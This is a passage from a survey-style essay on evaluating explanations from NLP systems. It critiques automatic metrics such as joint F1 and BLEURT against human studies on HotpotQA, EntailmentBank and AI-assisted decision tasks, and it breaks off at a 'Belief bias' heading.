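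Step 3 causes more problems than BLEURT. If the gold tree combines three facts in a single step, and a system first combines two of them and then adds the third, the system's tree gets a leaf F1 of 1 but a step F1 of 0, although the reasoning is valid. Dalvi and colleagues checked 50 trees by hand for the easiest version of the task, in which the system receives exactly the facts it needs. They judged 58% valid, while the automatic score was about 36%.

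### How later systems inherited the threshold

The threshold of 0.28 became part of the official scoring. *RLET* (2022), *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) and *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (2023) all use it to decide whether an intermediate conclusion is correct. Using the same threshold makes results comparable, but a value chosen from 300 pairs may be too strict or too lenient for a system that writes in a different style. GPT-3, which the 2023 paper also prompts to write trees, may be one such system.

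Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *METGEN*, kept the threshold but found a mistake in the official scoring code. The code gave full marks for the intermediate conclusions whenever their precision was 1, even if the system had left out some gold conclusions. The published score for the largest original system on the easiest task was 52.9%, but an updated version of the EntailmentBank paper gives 38.5%. This difference of 14.4 points is larger than many of the improvements that researchers report.

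Hong and colleagues also had three students judge whether trees for 100 questions were valid. When given exactly the right facts, their system scored 36% on the automatic metric and two competitors scored 35% each. The students accepted 53% of their system's trees and 46% and 47% of the competitors'. Both evaluations ranked their system first, but the automatic score made its clear lead look negligible. One reason is that the system combines only two statements at a time, so it could not get full marks on the 26% of test questions whose gold trees contain steps that combine more than two.

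Dalvi and colleagues distinguish the correctness of a line of reasoning from its utility, and leave open which parts of a tree a system should show to users. A tree with 17 steps, the longest in the dataset, might be valid but too long for a pupil who wants to know why the answer is right.

### Predicting ratings and predicting benefit

These studies test whether a metric predicts how people rate explanations. Finding out whether those ratings predict how much an explanation helps someone requires separate experiments in which people use the explanations. *I don't understand! Evaluation methods for natural language explanations* notes in its abstract that little work examines users' understanding.

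A moderate answer to the first question settles very little about the second. Let r₁ be the correlation between metric and rating, r₂ the correlation between rating and benefit, and r₃ the correlation between metric and benefit. Then r₃ can lie anywhere between

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With ExBAN's best value, r₁ = 0.39, and an assumed r₂ of 0.5, this range runs from −0.60 to 0.99. Even if ratings predicted benefit very well, with r₂ = 0.9, the metric's correlation with benefit could be slightly negative (−0.05).

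This can happen if the metric and the benefit depend on different qualities that raters care about. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) compared BLEU and BERTScore with human votes on explanations for common-sense questions. Both metrics agreed well with the votes on grammar but clearly disagreed with the votes on sufficiency and conciseness. If fluent writing raises both the metric's score and the raters' overall rating, the two will correlate, even if readers need a sufficient reason to judge the answer.

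Luo and colleagues cite ExBAN in favour of BLEURT and BERTScore, but recommend that all work on written explanations include some human evaluation, even if only on a sample. Many researchers still rely on similarity to the gold explanation. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024) uses BLEU and BERTScore on e-SNLI to estimate how plausible users would find explanations. *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025) combines such metrics with ratings by language models, and *M2-Verify* (2026) has a language model rate explanations for correctness, clarity and three other qualities. Like similarity scores, a language model's ratings may not match people's ratings, which may not match what helps people.

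## The HotpotQA leaderboard rated by users

HotpotQA's leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, which combines the scores for answers and supporting facts. Hendrik Schuff and colleagues ran two studies to test whether systems with a higher joint F1 give people better explanations. In 2020, they had people use the explanations to decide whether answers were right. In a larger study, they collected ratings of systems from the leaderboard.

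### Explanations that leave out the answer

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, examined the output of two HotpotQA systems by hand. They found that the systems sometimes took an answer from a sentence they did not show to the user, and sometimes showed sentences unrelated to the answer.

In their example, the question is about the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. The system correctly answers 900,000 km². It selects a sentence placing Ghanzi in the middle of the Kalahari Desert and another giving the area of Ghanzi itself, but omits the sentence with the size of the desert. Its joint F1 is 0.5, but the user cannot check the answer.

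To detect such cases, Schuff and colleagues proposed the answer-location score, LocA:

LocA = answers inside the selected facts / (all answers + answers outside the selected facts)

If a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 appear in the facts it selected and 20 appear elsewhere in the text, LocA is 80/120, or 0.67. The score doesn't require a gold explanation, so it also works for explanations of wrong answers. But a system can get a perfect LocA by selecting every sentence.

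A companion score, FARM, resembles ERASER's comprehensiveness. A program deletes up to four of the selected facts and records how often the system's answer changes, then does the same with facts the system did not select:

FARM = share of answers changed by deleting selected facts / (1 + share changed by deleting other facts)

These shares were 77.1% and 16.4% for an existing system, an improved version of HotpotQA's original baseline, which gives 0.66. Schuff and colleagues compared this system with two variants of their own. "Select and Forget" first chooses its facts, then blanks out the rest of the text and answers from those facts alone. The other variant keeps the original design but adds a penalty during training when the answer, the facts or both differ from the gold ones. The penalty is highest for a right answer with the wrong facts.

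### How well users judged the answers

Forty participants each saw 25 questions, with the answers and facts from one of the three systems or from the gold annotations, and judged whether each answer was correct. The last two columns of the table show the change from the original system in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages.

| System | Joint F1 | LocA | Precision of facts | Recall of facts | Correct judgements | Wrong answers accepted |
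|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5 | 60.5 | 78.0 | 85.3 | – | – |
| Select and Forget | 50.7 | 70.6 | 78.8 | 85.5 | +9.2 | −9.3 |
| Original with penalty | 49.7 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 93.3 | +10.8 | −6.4 |

The original system has the highest leaderboard score (joint F1), but it helped its users least, and they judged the answers worst.

Users of the system trained with the penalty judged answers correctly most often, although its supporting-fact F1 was the lowest of the three. It selects more sentences than the others, so it shows users more of the gold facts along with more irrelevant text. Readers can skip irrelevant text but cannot supply a missing fact. Users of this system also rejected about four points fewer right answers than users of the original system. With Select and Forget, the whole gain came from users accepting fewer wrong answers.

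LocA ranks the three systems correctly on how often users accept wrong answers, but the two new systems swap places when ranked on how often users judge answers correctly.

Schuff and colleagues report a correlation of −0.97 between joint F1 and correct judgements, but it comes from only three systems. Three unrelated points would give a correlation at least this strong about one time in six. Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, describes the comparison as including the gold explanations, but the published coefficients match the three systems alone. Including the gold explanations would make the correlation positive, because they have a perfect joint F1 and their users made the most correct judgements.

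The gold condition is a poor test because all its answers are right, so a user who accepts everything without reading would score 100%. The systems also gave different answers to the same questions, so some may have made errors that were easier to spot. The study shows that the system with the best joint F1 is not always the best one for users, but with about ten people per condition, it can't show how often this happens.

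The 2020 study nevertheless measured actual utility, meaning how much an explanation improves what users do. The thesis behind it, *Explainable question answering beyond F1* (2020), argues that a system should ultimately be judged by the value it adds for a person.

### Fifteen systems with five raters each

In the larger study, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff and colleagues used the test-set output of ten leaderboard systems. They added five synthetic systems that combine gold or random answers with gold facts, random facts or every sentence of the ten articles.

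Seventy-five crowd workers in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, evaluated the systems, with five workers assigned to each. Each worker saw 25 questions from a pool of 100, judged whether each answer was correct and rated two statements from 1 to 7. The utility statement was "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct." The consistency statement was that the explanation helps the worker understand how the model came up with its answer.

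At the end, workers rated their mental effort and filled in a standard four-item usability questionnaire, with items such as whether the system is frustrating to use. The researchers also recorded the time per question.

The table gives the average results, with submission dates from the official HotpotQA leaderboard.

| System | Submitted | Joint F1 | Usability (0–100) | Utility (1–7) | Consistency (1–7) | Seconds per question |
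|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FE2H on ALBERT | Jan 2022 | 0.77 | 97.5 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 82 |
| AMGN | Nov 2020 | 0.74 | 86.7 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 80 |
| Longformer | May 2020 | 0.73 | 86.7 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 42 |
| S2G-large | Jan 2021 | 0.72 | 88.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 51 |
| HGN | Sep 2019 | 0.71 | 90.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 64 |
| Text-CAN | Feb 2021 | 0.66 | 86.7 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 94 |
| SAE | Aug 2019 | 0.63 | 86.7 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 87 |
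| IRC | Jun 2020 | 0.59 | 83.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 118 |
| GRN | Mar 2019 | 0.58 | 68.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 75 |
| DecompRC | Feb 2019 | 0.45 | 78.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 43 |
| Gold answers, gold facts | – | 1.00 | 83.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 41 |
| Gold answers, every sentence | – | 0.12 | 85.8 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 75 |
| Gold answers, random facts | – | 0.00 | 15.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 44 |
| Random answers, gold facts | – | 0.02 | 20.8 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 44 |
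| Random answers, random facts | – | 0.00 | 23.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 49 |

SAE is Tu and colleagues' *Select, Answer and Explain*.

Only five people rated each system, and their ratings differed a lot. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.30 for utility and 0.33 for consistency. The standard deviation of both ratings was about 2 points on the seven-point scale. Most of the submitted systems differ by less than half a point, which is too little to rank them. Time per question also varied a lot. Workers spent 42 seconds on Longformer and 94 on Text-CAN, although both systems' explanations average about 56 words.

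Schuff and colleagues respond that they wanted to record subjective impressions, so disagreement between raters is part of the result. That is reasonable, but more raters would have made the averages more reliable. They simulated using fewer questions and found that the correlations settled at about 20 questions, but they did not vary the raters, who are scarcer here.

The workers also did not need the answers, and the instructions asked them to rely on the explanation instead of searching the internet. A journalist checking a fact before publication might read more carefully and be less forgiving of a sentence missing from the explanation.

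Finally, the study mostly measured perceived utility. The workers judged whether each answer was correct, so the researchers could have counted how often the workers were right, as in 2020, but they reported these judgements as average ratings instead.

### Joint F1 and the ratings

Schuff and colleagues report that most Kendall correlations between automatic scores and human ratings are below 0.5. The correlation between joint F1 and consistency is moderate. They calculated the correlations from individual workers' sessions, so differences between workers probably lower them.

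The averages in the table avoid some of this noise and show that agreement with joint F1 depends on which rating is used. The ten submitted systems form 45 pairs. Joint F1 and usability rank 33 of these pairs in the same order and 6 in the opposite order, and the other 6 are tied on usability, which gives a tau of 0.60. For utility, 19 pairs agree, 16 conflict and 10 are tied, which gives a tau of 0.07. Joint F1 therefore gives some indication of how pleasant people find a system to use, but almost none of whether they feel its explanations help them check an answer.

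Even the agreement on usability comes mainly from the best and worst systems. Without FE2H on ALBERT and the three systems with the lowest joint F1, 4 pairs agree and 5 conflict. The pattern was similar for BLEU in the SemEval competition.

One synthetic system shows why utility and joint F1 differ, and why a single score cannot reflect both utility and consistency. It pairs random answers with gold facts, and its joint F1 is only 0.02 because nearly all its answers are wrong. But workers rated its explanations 5.4 out of 7 for utility, since the gold facts let them see that the answer was wrong. They rated the same explanations only 2.1 for consistency, because the facts could not show how the system had arrived at a random answer.

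Schuff and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together. Each group represents an underlying factor, and a measure's loading is its correlation with that factor. They sorted 20 measures into four groups:

- the automatic answer scores, with people's ratings of answer correctness
- the supporting-fact scores, with joint F1 and joint exact match
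- the ratings of consistency, usability and utility, with completion time, joint precision, joint recall and LocA
- the number of sentences and the number of words in the explanation

The automatic answer scores track what people think of the answers. Joint F1, which decides the ranking, shares no factor with any human rating. Schuff and colleagues conclude that no automatic explanation score corresponds to a particular human rating, and that joint precision, joint recall and LocA may capture perceived quality better than joint F1.

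The separation is less clear than the grouping suggests. Each measure appears only under the factor where its loading is highest, and joint F1's loading on its factor is only 0.55. Joint precision and joint recall have loadings of 0.53 and 0.64 on the factor that includes the ratings. Because joint F1 is calculated from those two, it is probably related to that factor too. The number of factors is also uncertain. Of 14 methods for choosing it, four gave four factors, and the results ranged from 1 to 19.

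LocA's place in the analysis is doubtful for a different reason. Schuff and colleagues use S2G-large as their example of contradictory scores, because it came third on usability but had the lowest LocA of the submitted systems, 0.12. That value must be a measurement error, because the leaderboard lists S2G-large as getting both the answer and the facts exactly right on 45.8% of the questions. Since gold answers almost always appear in the gold facts, at least 45 in 100 of its answers must lie inside the selected facts, so its LocA must be about 0.30 or more.

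For this study, the researchers did not have the positions of the answers in the text, so they searched for the answers as strings. The leaderboard ignores capitals and punctuation, so a system that writes its answers in lower case would lose no points there, but a literal search could miss its answers.

### Gold facts or every sentence

Two synthetic systems directly test the assumption behind F1 that irrelevant text makes an explanation worse. Both show gold answers, one with only the gold facts and the other with every sentence. The gold explanations average 2.4 sentences and 58 words. The version with every sentence averages 41 sentences and 924 words, and its joint F1 is 0.12. Yet workers rated its usability at 85.8, compared with 83.3 for the gold explanations.

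Schuff and colleagues write that the gold explanations came eighth on usability, but by their own figures the gold explanations tied with IRC for ninth. They would be eighth only if the version with every sentence were left out. Schuff's dissertation has the same discrepancy.

They see the result as a sign that users' needs differ from what HotpotQA's designers assumed. The usability figures are too close to support that. Each of the four questionnaire items is worth up to 6 points, so five workers can give a system at most 120. The version with every sentence got 103 points and the gold explanations got 100. One worker giving slightly higher ratings could account for the difference.

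When asked about the explanations themselves, workers rated the gold facts above the 924-word text for both utility (6.2 against 5.6) and consistency (6.1 against 5.0). They also needed less time per question with the gold facts, 41 seconds instead of 75. Since 75 seconds is far too short to read 924 words carefully, the workers must have skimmed the longer text for the relevant sentences.

People preferred short explanations, but much less strongly than joint F1 implies. Explanations that showed every sentence got the same utility rating as those of AMGN, whose joint F1 was 0.74. Workers reacted far more strongly to missing evidence, rating gold answers with random facts 2.4 for utility and 15.8 for usability. As in the 2020 study, irrelevant sentences slowed users somewhat, while missing ones left them unable to check the answer. A metric for this use should therefore give recall more weight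 than precision, at least while the text is short enough to skim.

### Goodhart's law on a leaderboard

Leaderboards are particularly at risk from Goodhart's law, which Hsia and colleagues demonstrated on ERASER's scores, because developers compete to raise a single number. Schuff and colleagues looked for signs of this in the history of the HotpotQA leaderboard.

Schuff and colleagues divided the submissions into five overlapping 12-month windows, from January 2019 to January 2022, and calculated the correlation between joint F1 and the user ratings in each. The correlations were moderately positive in the early windows but low or even negative in the later ones. They interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law and suspect that ranking by several scores would have slowed the decline.

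This trend is based on very few systems. Going by the submission dates, no window contains more than four of the ten rated systems. The last window contains S2G-large, Text-CAN and possibly FE2H on ALBERT, which its developers submitted on 28 January 2022. The ratings in that window therefore come from 10 workers, or 15 if FE2H is included.

The correlations could also have fallen because the later systems scored closer together, without any change in what joint F1 measures. In the first window, joint F1 ranges from 0.45 to 0.71, and users rate the weak systems clearly lower. From July 2020 to July 2021, it ranges only from 0.66 to 0.74. When systems are this similar, random differences between raters can easily change their order, which weakens the correlation.

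Goodhart's law makes a more specific prediction. If developers had learned to raise joint F1 without improving their explanations, later systems should get lower ratings than earlier ones with the same joint F1. The table allows two such comparisons:

- HGN from 2019 and S2G-large from 2021 have a joint F1 of 0.71 and 0.72. Their usability is 90.0 and 88.3, and their utility 6.3 and 6.1.
- SAE from 2019 and Text-CAN from 2021 have a joint F1 of 0.63 and 0.66. They have the same usability and utility, and Text-CAN is 0.1 points ahead on consistency.

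The later systems do about as well as the earlier ones, though two comparisons with five workers per system cannot rule out a decline. The HotpotQA ratings are therefore weak evidence that years of competition made joint F1 a weaker measure, although such an effect is plausible for a leaderboard score.

### Testing the scores again

Schuff and colleagues recommend checking every automatic score against people before relying on it. Researchers could compare the score with people's ratings, how long they take or how well they do a task. A new benchmark has too few systems for such a test, so Schuff and colleagues accept a "grace period" in which its designers can only assume that the score works. Once a handful of systems exist, the designers should run the test and repeat it from time to time.

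They add that the quality of an explanation depends on its user, so a successful test holds only for the kind of people who took part. For example, a score that works for school pupils may not work for NLP researchers.

Schuff and colleagues also want studies with people to continue after a score has passed the test. Leaderboard organisers could regularly have people assess some of the submitted systems, and developers could do the same with a system once they have finished tuning it. They advise combining ratings with measures of what people do and with written comments. In their study, one worker treated every answer as incorrect until the system had proved it correct. Other workers may have given plausible answers the benefit of the doubt, and the average rating hides that difference.

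Re-testing a score now and then costs money, but much less than running a study for every new system. The studies also need enough participants. This one had 75 workers, which was enough to confirm the obvious point that random facts are useless but too few to rank the better systems.

The HotpotQA leaderboard did not adopt these proposals. In 2025, it still ranked systems by joint F1, and the most recent entry in the distractor setting was Beam Retrieval from August 2023.

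### Ranking by Pareto fronts

Schuff and colleagues propose using Pareto fronts to order a leaderboard's systems if one score is not enough. Unlike averaging several scores, this doesn't require anyone to decide how many seconds of reading time are worth one point of utility.

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the first front and share rank 1. The organisers then remove these systems, give rank 2 to the undominated systems among the rest, and repeat until every system has a rank.

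Suppose a study measures how often users judge answers correctly and how useful they say the explanations are:

| System | Correct judgements | Utility (1–7) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 4.5 | 1 |
| B | 78% | 6.0 | 1 |
| C | 76% | 5.5 | 2 |
| D | 70% | 5.8 | 2 |
| E | 69% | 5.2 | 3 |

A has the best judgements and B the best ratings, so neither dominates the other. B beats C and D on both measures. Once A and B are removed, C and D share rank 2, because C has better judgements and D has better ratings. Both beat E. There is therefore no reason to choose C, D or E, and readers can choose between A and B based on what the system is for.

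Now a developer submits system F, whose users judge only 55% of the answers correctly but rate its explanations 6.1. No other system has a higher utility rating, so F shares rank 1 with A and B, although its users make the most mistakes. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that developers could exploit the method this way by optimising a single measure. They consider an improvement truly remarkable only if it creates a new front.

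This problem gets worse with each added measure, because each one gives a system another chance to be the best at something. If 15 systems got random scores on six unrelated measures, about 13 would share rank 1 on average. Schuff and colleagues therefore advise adding measures only when there are enough systems.

The user-based ranking compares fifteen systems on six measures: usability, utility, consistency, answer correctness, mental effort and time. Eight systems share rank 1, including the one that gives random answers with gold facts. Workers rejected its wrong answers quickly and with little effort, and no other system matched or beat it on both measures.

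IRC, which was 63rd on the leaderboard, also has rank 1. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a combination of strengths that joint F1 misses. But HGN has better averages than IRC on five of the six measures, and both have 6.3 on utility. IRC's rank must therefore come from a difference in utility that disappears in rounding. With five raters per system, such a small difference is meaningless, but the method treats it like any other. Organisers who use Pareto fronts would have to ignore differences within the margin of error, which requires more raters than this study had.

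## User experiments: what the scores leave out about people

The verb "explain" involves an explainer, a thing explained and a listener. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses this point of grammar to introduce the psychologist Denis Hilton's 1990 theory of explanation as conversation. In Hilton's theory, the explainer first works out what caused an event and then chooses what to tell a particular listener. That choice follows the rules of cooperative conversation, such as being truthful, giving the right amount of detail and keeping to the question. According to a summary in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), the aim is to resolve a "puzzle" in the listener's mind, so a good explanation concentrates on causes the listener may not already understand.

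If Hilton is right, the quality of an explanation depends on the reader's goals, knowledge and language. For the question about Malfunkshun, a fan who knows who sang for Mother Love Bone needs only the sentence that names his earlier band. Someone new to the band also needs the sentences that connect the singer with the album "Apple", and someone who reads no English needs a translation. A person deciding whether to use the system again would rather know what kinds of mistakes it makes, which none of the five gold sentences describes. A system that selects those five sentences has an F1 of 1 for all four readers.

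Comparing an explanation with a single gold explanation assumes that every reader has the same question (why the gold answer is right), the same level of knowledge (whatever the annotator had in mind) and the same language. The comparison also scores only the text. Only experiments with people can measure what happens when someone reads the explanation and acts on it.

### Predicting what a model will do

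People may want an explanation so they know what to expect from a system next time. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed forward simulation to test this, but Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, objected that many explanations reveal the output when participants see them with the input. LIME, for instance, comes with an estimated probability for each label, so participants can read the answer from these probabilities without understanding anything about the model.

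They designed a forward test that avoids this:

1. Participants study 16 inputs with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the first 16 inputs again, now with explanations.
4. They repeat their predictions for the new inputs, which still have no explanations.

In their counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its correct label and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction. Half of the model's predictions in the forward test were wrong, and half of the alterations in the counterfactual test changed the prediction, so participants could not do well by always giving the correct label or always expecting the same output.

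Hase and Bansal used two classifiers. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME lists five words or facts with their estimated weights.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as a word that almost guarantees the same prediction whenever it is present.
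- Prototype is a classifier that labels an input like the most similar of its stored examples, and it shows the user that example.
- Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the prediction flips.
- Composite combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten took part twice, and the analysis covers 39 completed tests with 2,166 answers. The table shows participants' accuracy before they saw the explanations and the change afterwards, in percentage points. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

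| | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant: LIME on the income data and Prototype in the counterfactual test. Even these are weak evidence, because about one in 20 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and there were 20 comparisons. Participants also had more practice by the time they answered with explanations, and no control group repeated the test without explanations.

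The other explanations may still have helped, even though the measured changes were small. The margin of error is 8 to 13 points in either direction, so LIME may have raised accuracy on film reviews by as much as 10 points.

One test item shows why an explanation of one prediction may not help with the next. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's rule for this prediction was that the sentence contains "bittersweet". The altered sentence replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and gave participants no basis for predicting the model's output. Across all methods, participants who had read an explanation gave only 7 correct answers out of 13 on this item.

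Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On film reviews, LIME got the highest average rating, 4.8, although it had raised accuracy by only one point. They also checked whether people who rated an explanation higher were more often right about the altered input. For film reviews, they estimate that accuracy differs by between −2.9 and +5.2 points when the rating is 5 instead of 4. The result for the income data is nearly the same. They found no evidence that ratings predict how much an explanation helps, but the range doesn't rule out a useful relationship. At its upper end, a difference of three rating points could mean a difference of about 15 points in accuracy.

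Researchers still distinguish between forward and counterfactual tests, as in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). They now often apply such tests to self-explanations by large language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), both people and language models make the predictions.

### Deciding with an AI's advice

A person who uses an AI system for advice needs to know whether to follow its output. They don't need to predict the output, because they can already see it. An explanation helps if it leads them to accept more of the right answers, reject more of the wrong ones, or both. If it makes them accept wrong answers, it causes over-reliance.

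*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), a study of 1,626 crowd workers by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, began with a problem in earlier studies. Several had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still. In one study on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them follow it looks helpful.

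Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where the AI was about as accurate as a person. Participants labelled 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants earned money for each right answer, and on the reviews they got a bonus for reaching 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

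About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, or the words that supported each possible answer. For logic questions, it was a short written argument.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Showing them the AI's recommendation and confidence raised this to 89%, above the AI's own 84%. Also highlighting words that supported the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. On the other two tasks, explanations also brought no significant improvement over showing confidence alone.

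This average hides a change in behaviour. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The following invented figures show how the two effects can cancel out for an AI that is right 84% of the time:

| | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
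| Without explanations | 95% | 55% | 88.6% |
| With explanations | 96% | 50% | 88.6% |

An explanation that only makes people accept a model's answers more often can leave overall accuracy unchanged. Whether this does harm depends on how serious the mistakes are that people no longer catch.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to spot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from these mistakes to rely on the AI less.

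For reviews, one condition replaced the AI's highlighting with phrases that one of the researchers had picked as the most convincing evidence for each label. These phrases are close to what a benchmark would use as a gold rationale, so they would score well on F1. On beer reviews, 53% of people found them useful, compared with 38% for the AI's own highlighting. But they made no significant difference to accuracy.

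In a sample of written comments, 42% of participants who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlighting to read faster. This may be part of why the explanations did so little to expose mistakes.

The AI in this experiment was based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems. It is a separate question whether people would respond to explanations in the same way if the AI were much better than they are. Its mistakes would be rarer, but people would also be less likely to notice them on their own.

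### Preferring one explanation and deciding better with another

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared what people prefer with how well they decide. Their study used photographs of food instead of text. Participants saw 24 plates and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave recommendations that were right 75% of the time. It explained half of them by listing the ingredients it had recognised and the other half by showing four plates it had classed as similar.

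The analysis covers 102 crowd workers, of whom 65 saw explanations. Among these 65, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more. Their decisions were as follows:

| | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List of ingredients | 81% | 48% |
| Similar plates | 78% | 63% |

The 15-point difference in the last column is significant, and the 3-point difference in the other direction is not. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. People therefore performed worse with the system they preferred only when its recommendations were wrong, a condition that later accounts of the study sometimes omit. Each participant saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and obtained the same main results.

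Buçinca and colleagues found that explanations improved decisions, while Bansal and colleagues did not. In the first study, people who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's recommendation. The two studies' results may differ because the first had just 19 people in its comparison group, or because its AI never displayed its confidence. An explanation has less to add when people can already use the AI's confidence to judge when to be careful. Even with explanations, participants in the first study did no better than the 75% they would have achieved by always following the AI.

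Another 183 people did a forward simulation with the same plates, predicting the AI's decision instead of making their own. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but 62% preferred the similar plates, reversing the preference of people who made their own decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people who must predict the AI have to study its explanations, while people who make their own decisions can skim or ignore them. In another study, 11 people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task. Asking people to comment on explanations may therefore be enough to change how they use them.

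Good simulatability therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions. In this study, one kind of explanation helped people catch far more of the AI's mistakes, but the results of the prediction task did not indicate that it would.

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, looked for a similar gap in free-text explanations, but measured usefulness to a classifier instead of a person. They trained one language model to write explanations only and another to write explanations and predict the label as well. Three of the researchers judged 200 examples from e-SNLI and 200 from ECQA, a set of explained common-sense questions. They then gave the explanations to a classifier based on BERT and measured its accuracy. These are the results for ECQA:

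| Explanations | Judged to give valid reasoning | BERTScore | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.8% |
| From the model that only explains | 28.5% | 0.31 | 46.0% |
| From the model that also predicts | 10.7% | 0.25 | 46.8% |
| Gold | 49.0% | – | 94.5% |

The model that only explains scored higher with both the raters and BERTScore, but its explanations were no more useful to the classifier. One question asked how an archaeologist felt on seeing artefacts he knew were fake, and the proposed answer was "painful memories". The model that only explains gave the sensible explanation that painful memories are not a feeling. The other model wrote that a person "in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person". Kunz and colleagues suspect that such nonsense can help a classifier by mentioning a better answer, in this case embarrassment.

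A person would probably find that sentence useless, so the experiment does not show that ratings fail to predict benefit to people. Similarly, the classifier reached 94.5% with the gold explanations, although the raters found valid reasoning in only half of them. Some just state that an answer is not correct, which gives the classifier the label but teaches a reader nothing, so researchers who call an explanation useful need to specify for whom and for what.

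### Misreading highlighted words

The experiments described so far assume that people understand what an explanation means. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this assumption for the simplest case, where a darker colour behind a word means the word mattered more to the model.

Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences each from online reviews and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The colours marking each word's importance were random. If people read them correctly, their ratings should depend only on the colour, and any other influence must come from the reader or the display. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to about 7,400 ratings to separate the effect of colour from that of other factors.

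Colour had by far the largest effect, so people understood the basic idea. But for the same colour, ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. The rise is probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings were also higher in short sentences and rose gradually during the experiment.

Two more studies checked these results, one with 25 German speakers who rated words in a fact-checking task and one with 60 people who rated English reviews with real importance scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length had a significant effect in all three studies, while most other factors mattered in only one or two. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the word-length effect again with Wikipedia passages and importance scores from SHAP.

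Even a perfectly faithful explanation can leave its reader with a false belief about the model. Suppose a classifier relies equally on both words in "not terrible" and the display gives them the same colour. Readers will tend to think that "terrible" mattered more. ERASER's scores cannot detect this, because token F1 gives both words the same weight and comprehensiveness depends only on how the model's output changes when they are removed.

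Changing the display can partly fix this problem. In the third study, participants also saw sentences with a bar above each word instead of a coloured background, and the effect of word length disappeared. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the expected errors stopped the upward drift in ratings but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither display removed most of the other influences. Designers can therefore improve how people read an explanation without changing the explanation method, but comparing the explanation with a gold rationale would not detect this improvement.

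### Belief bias

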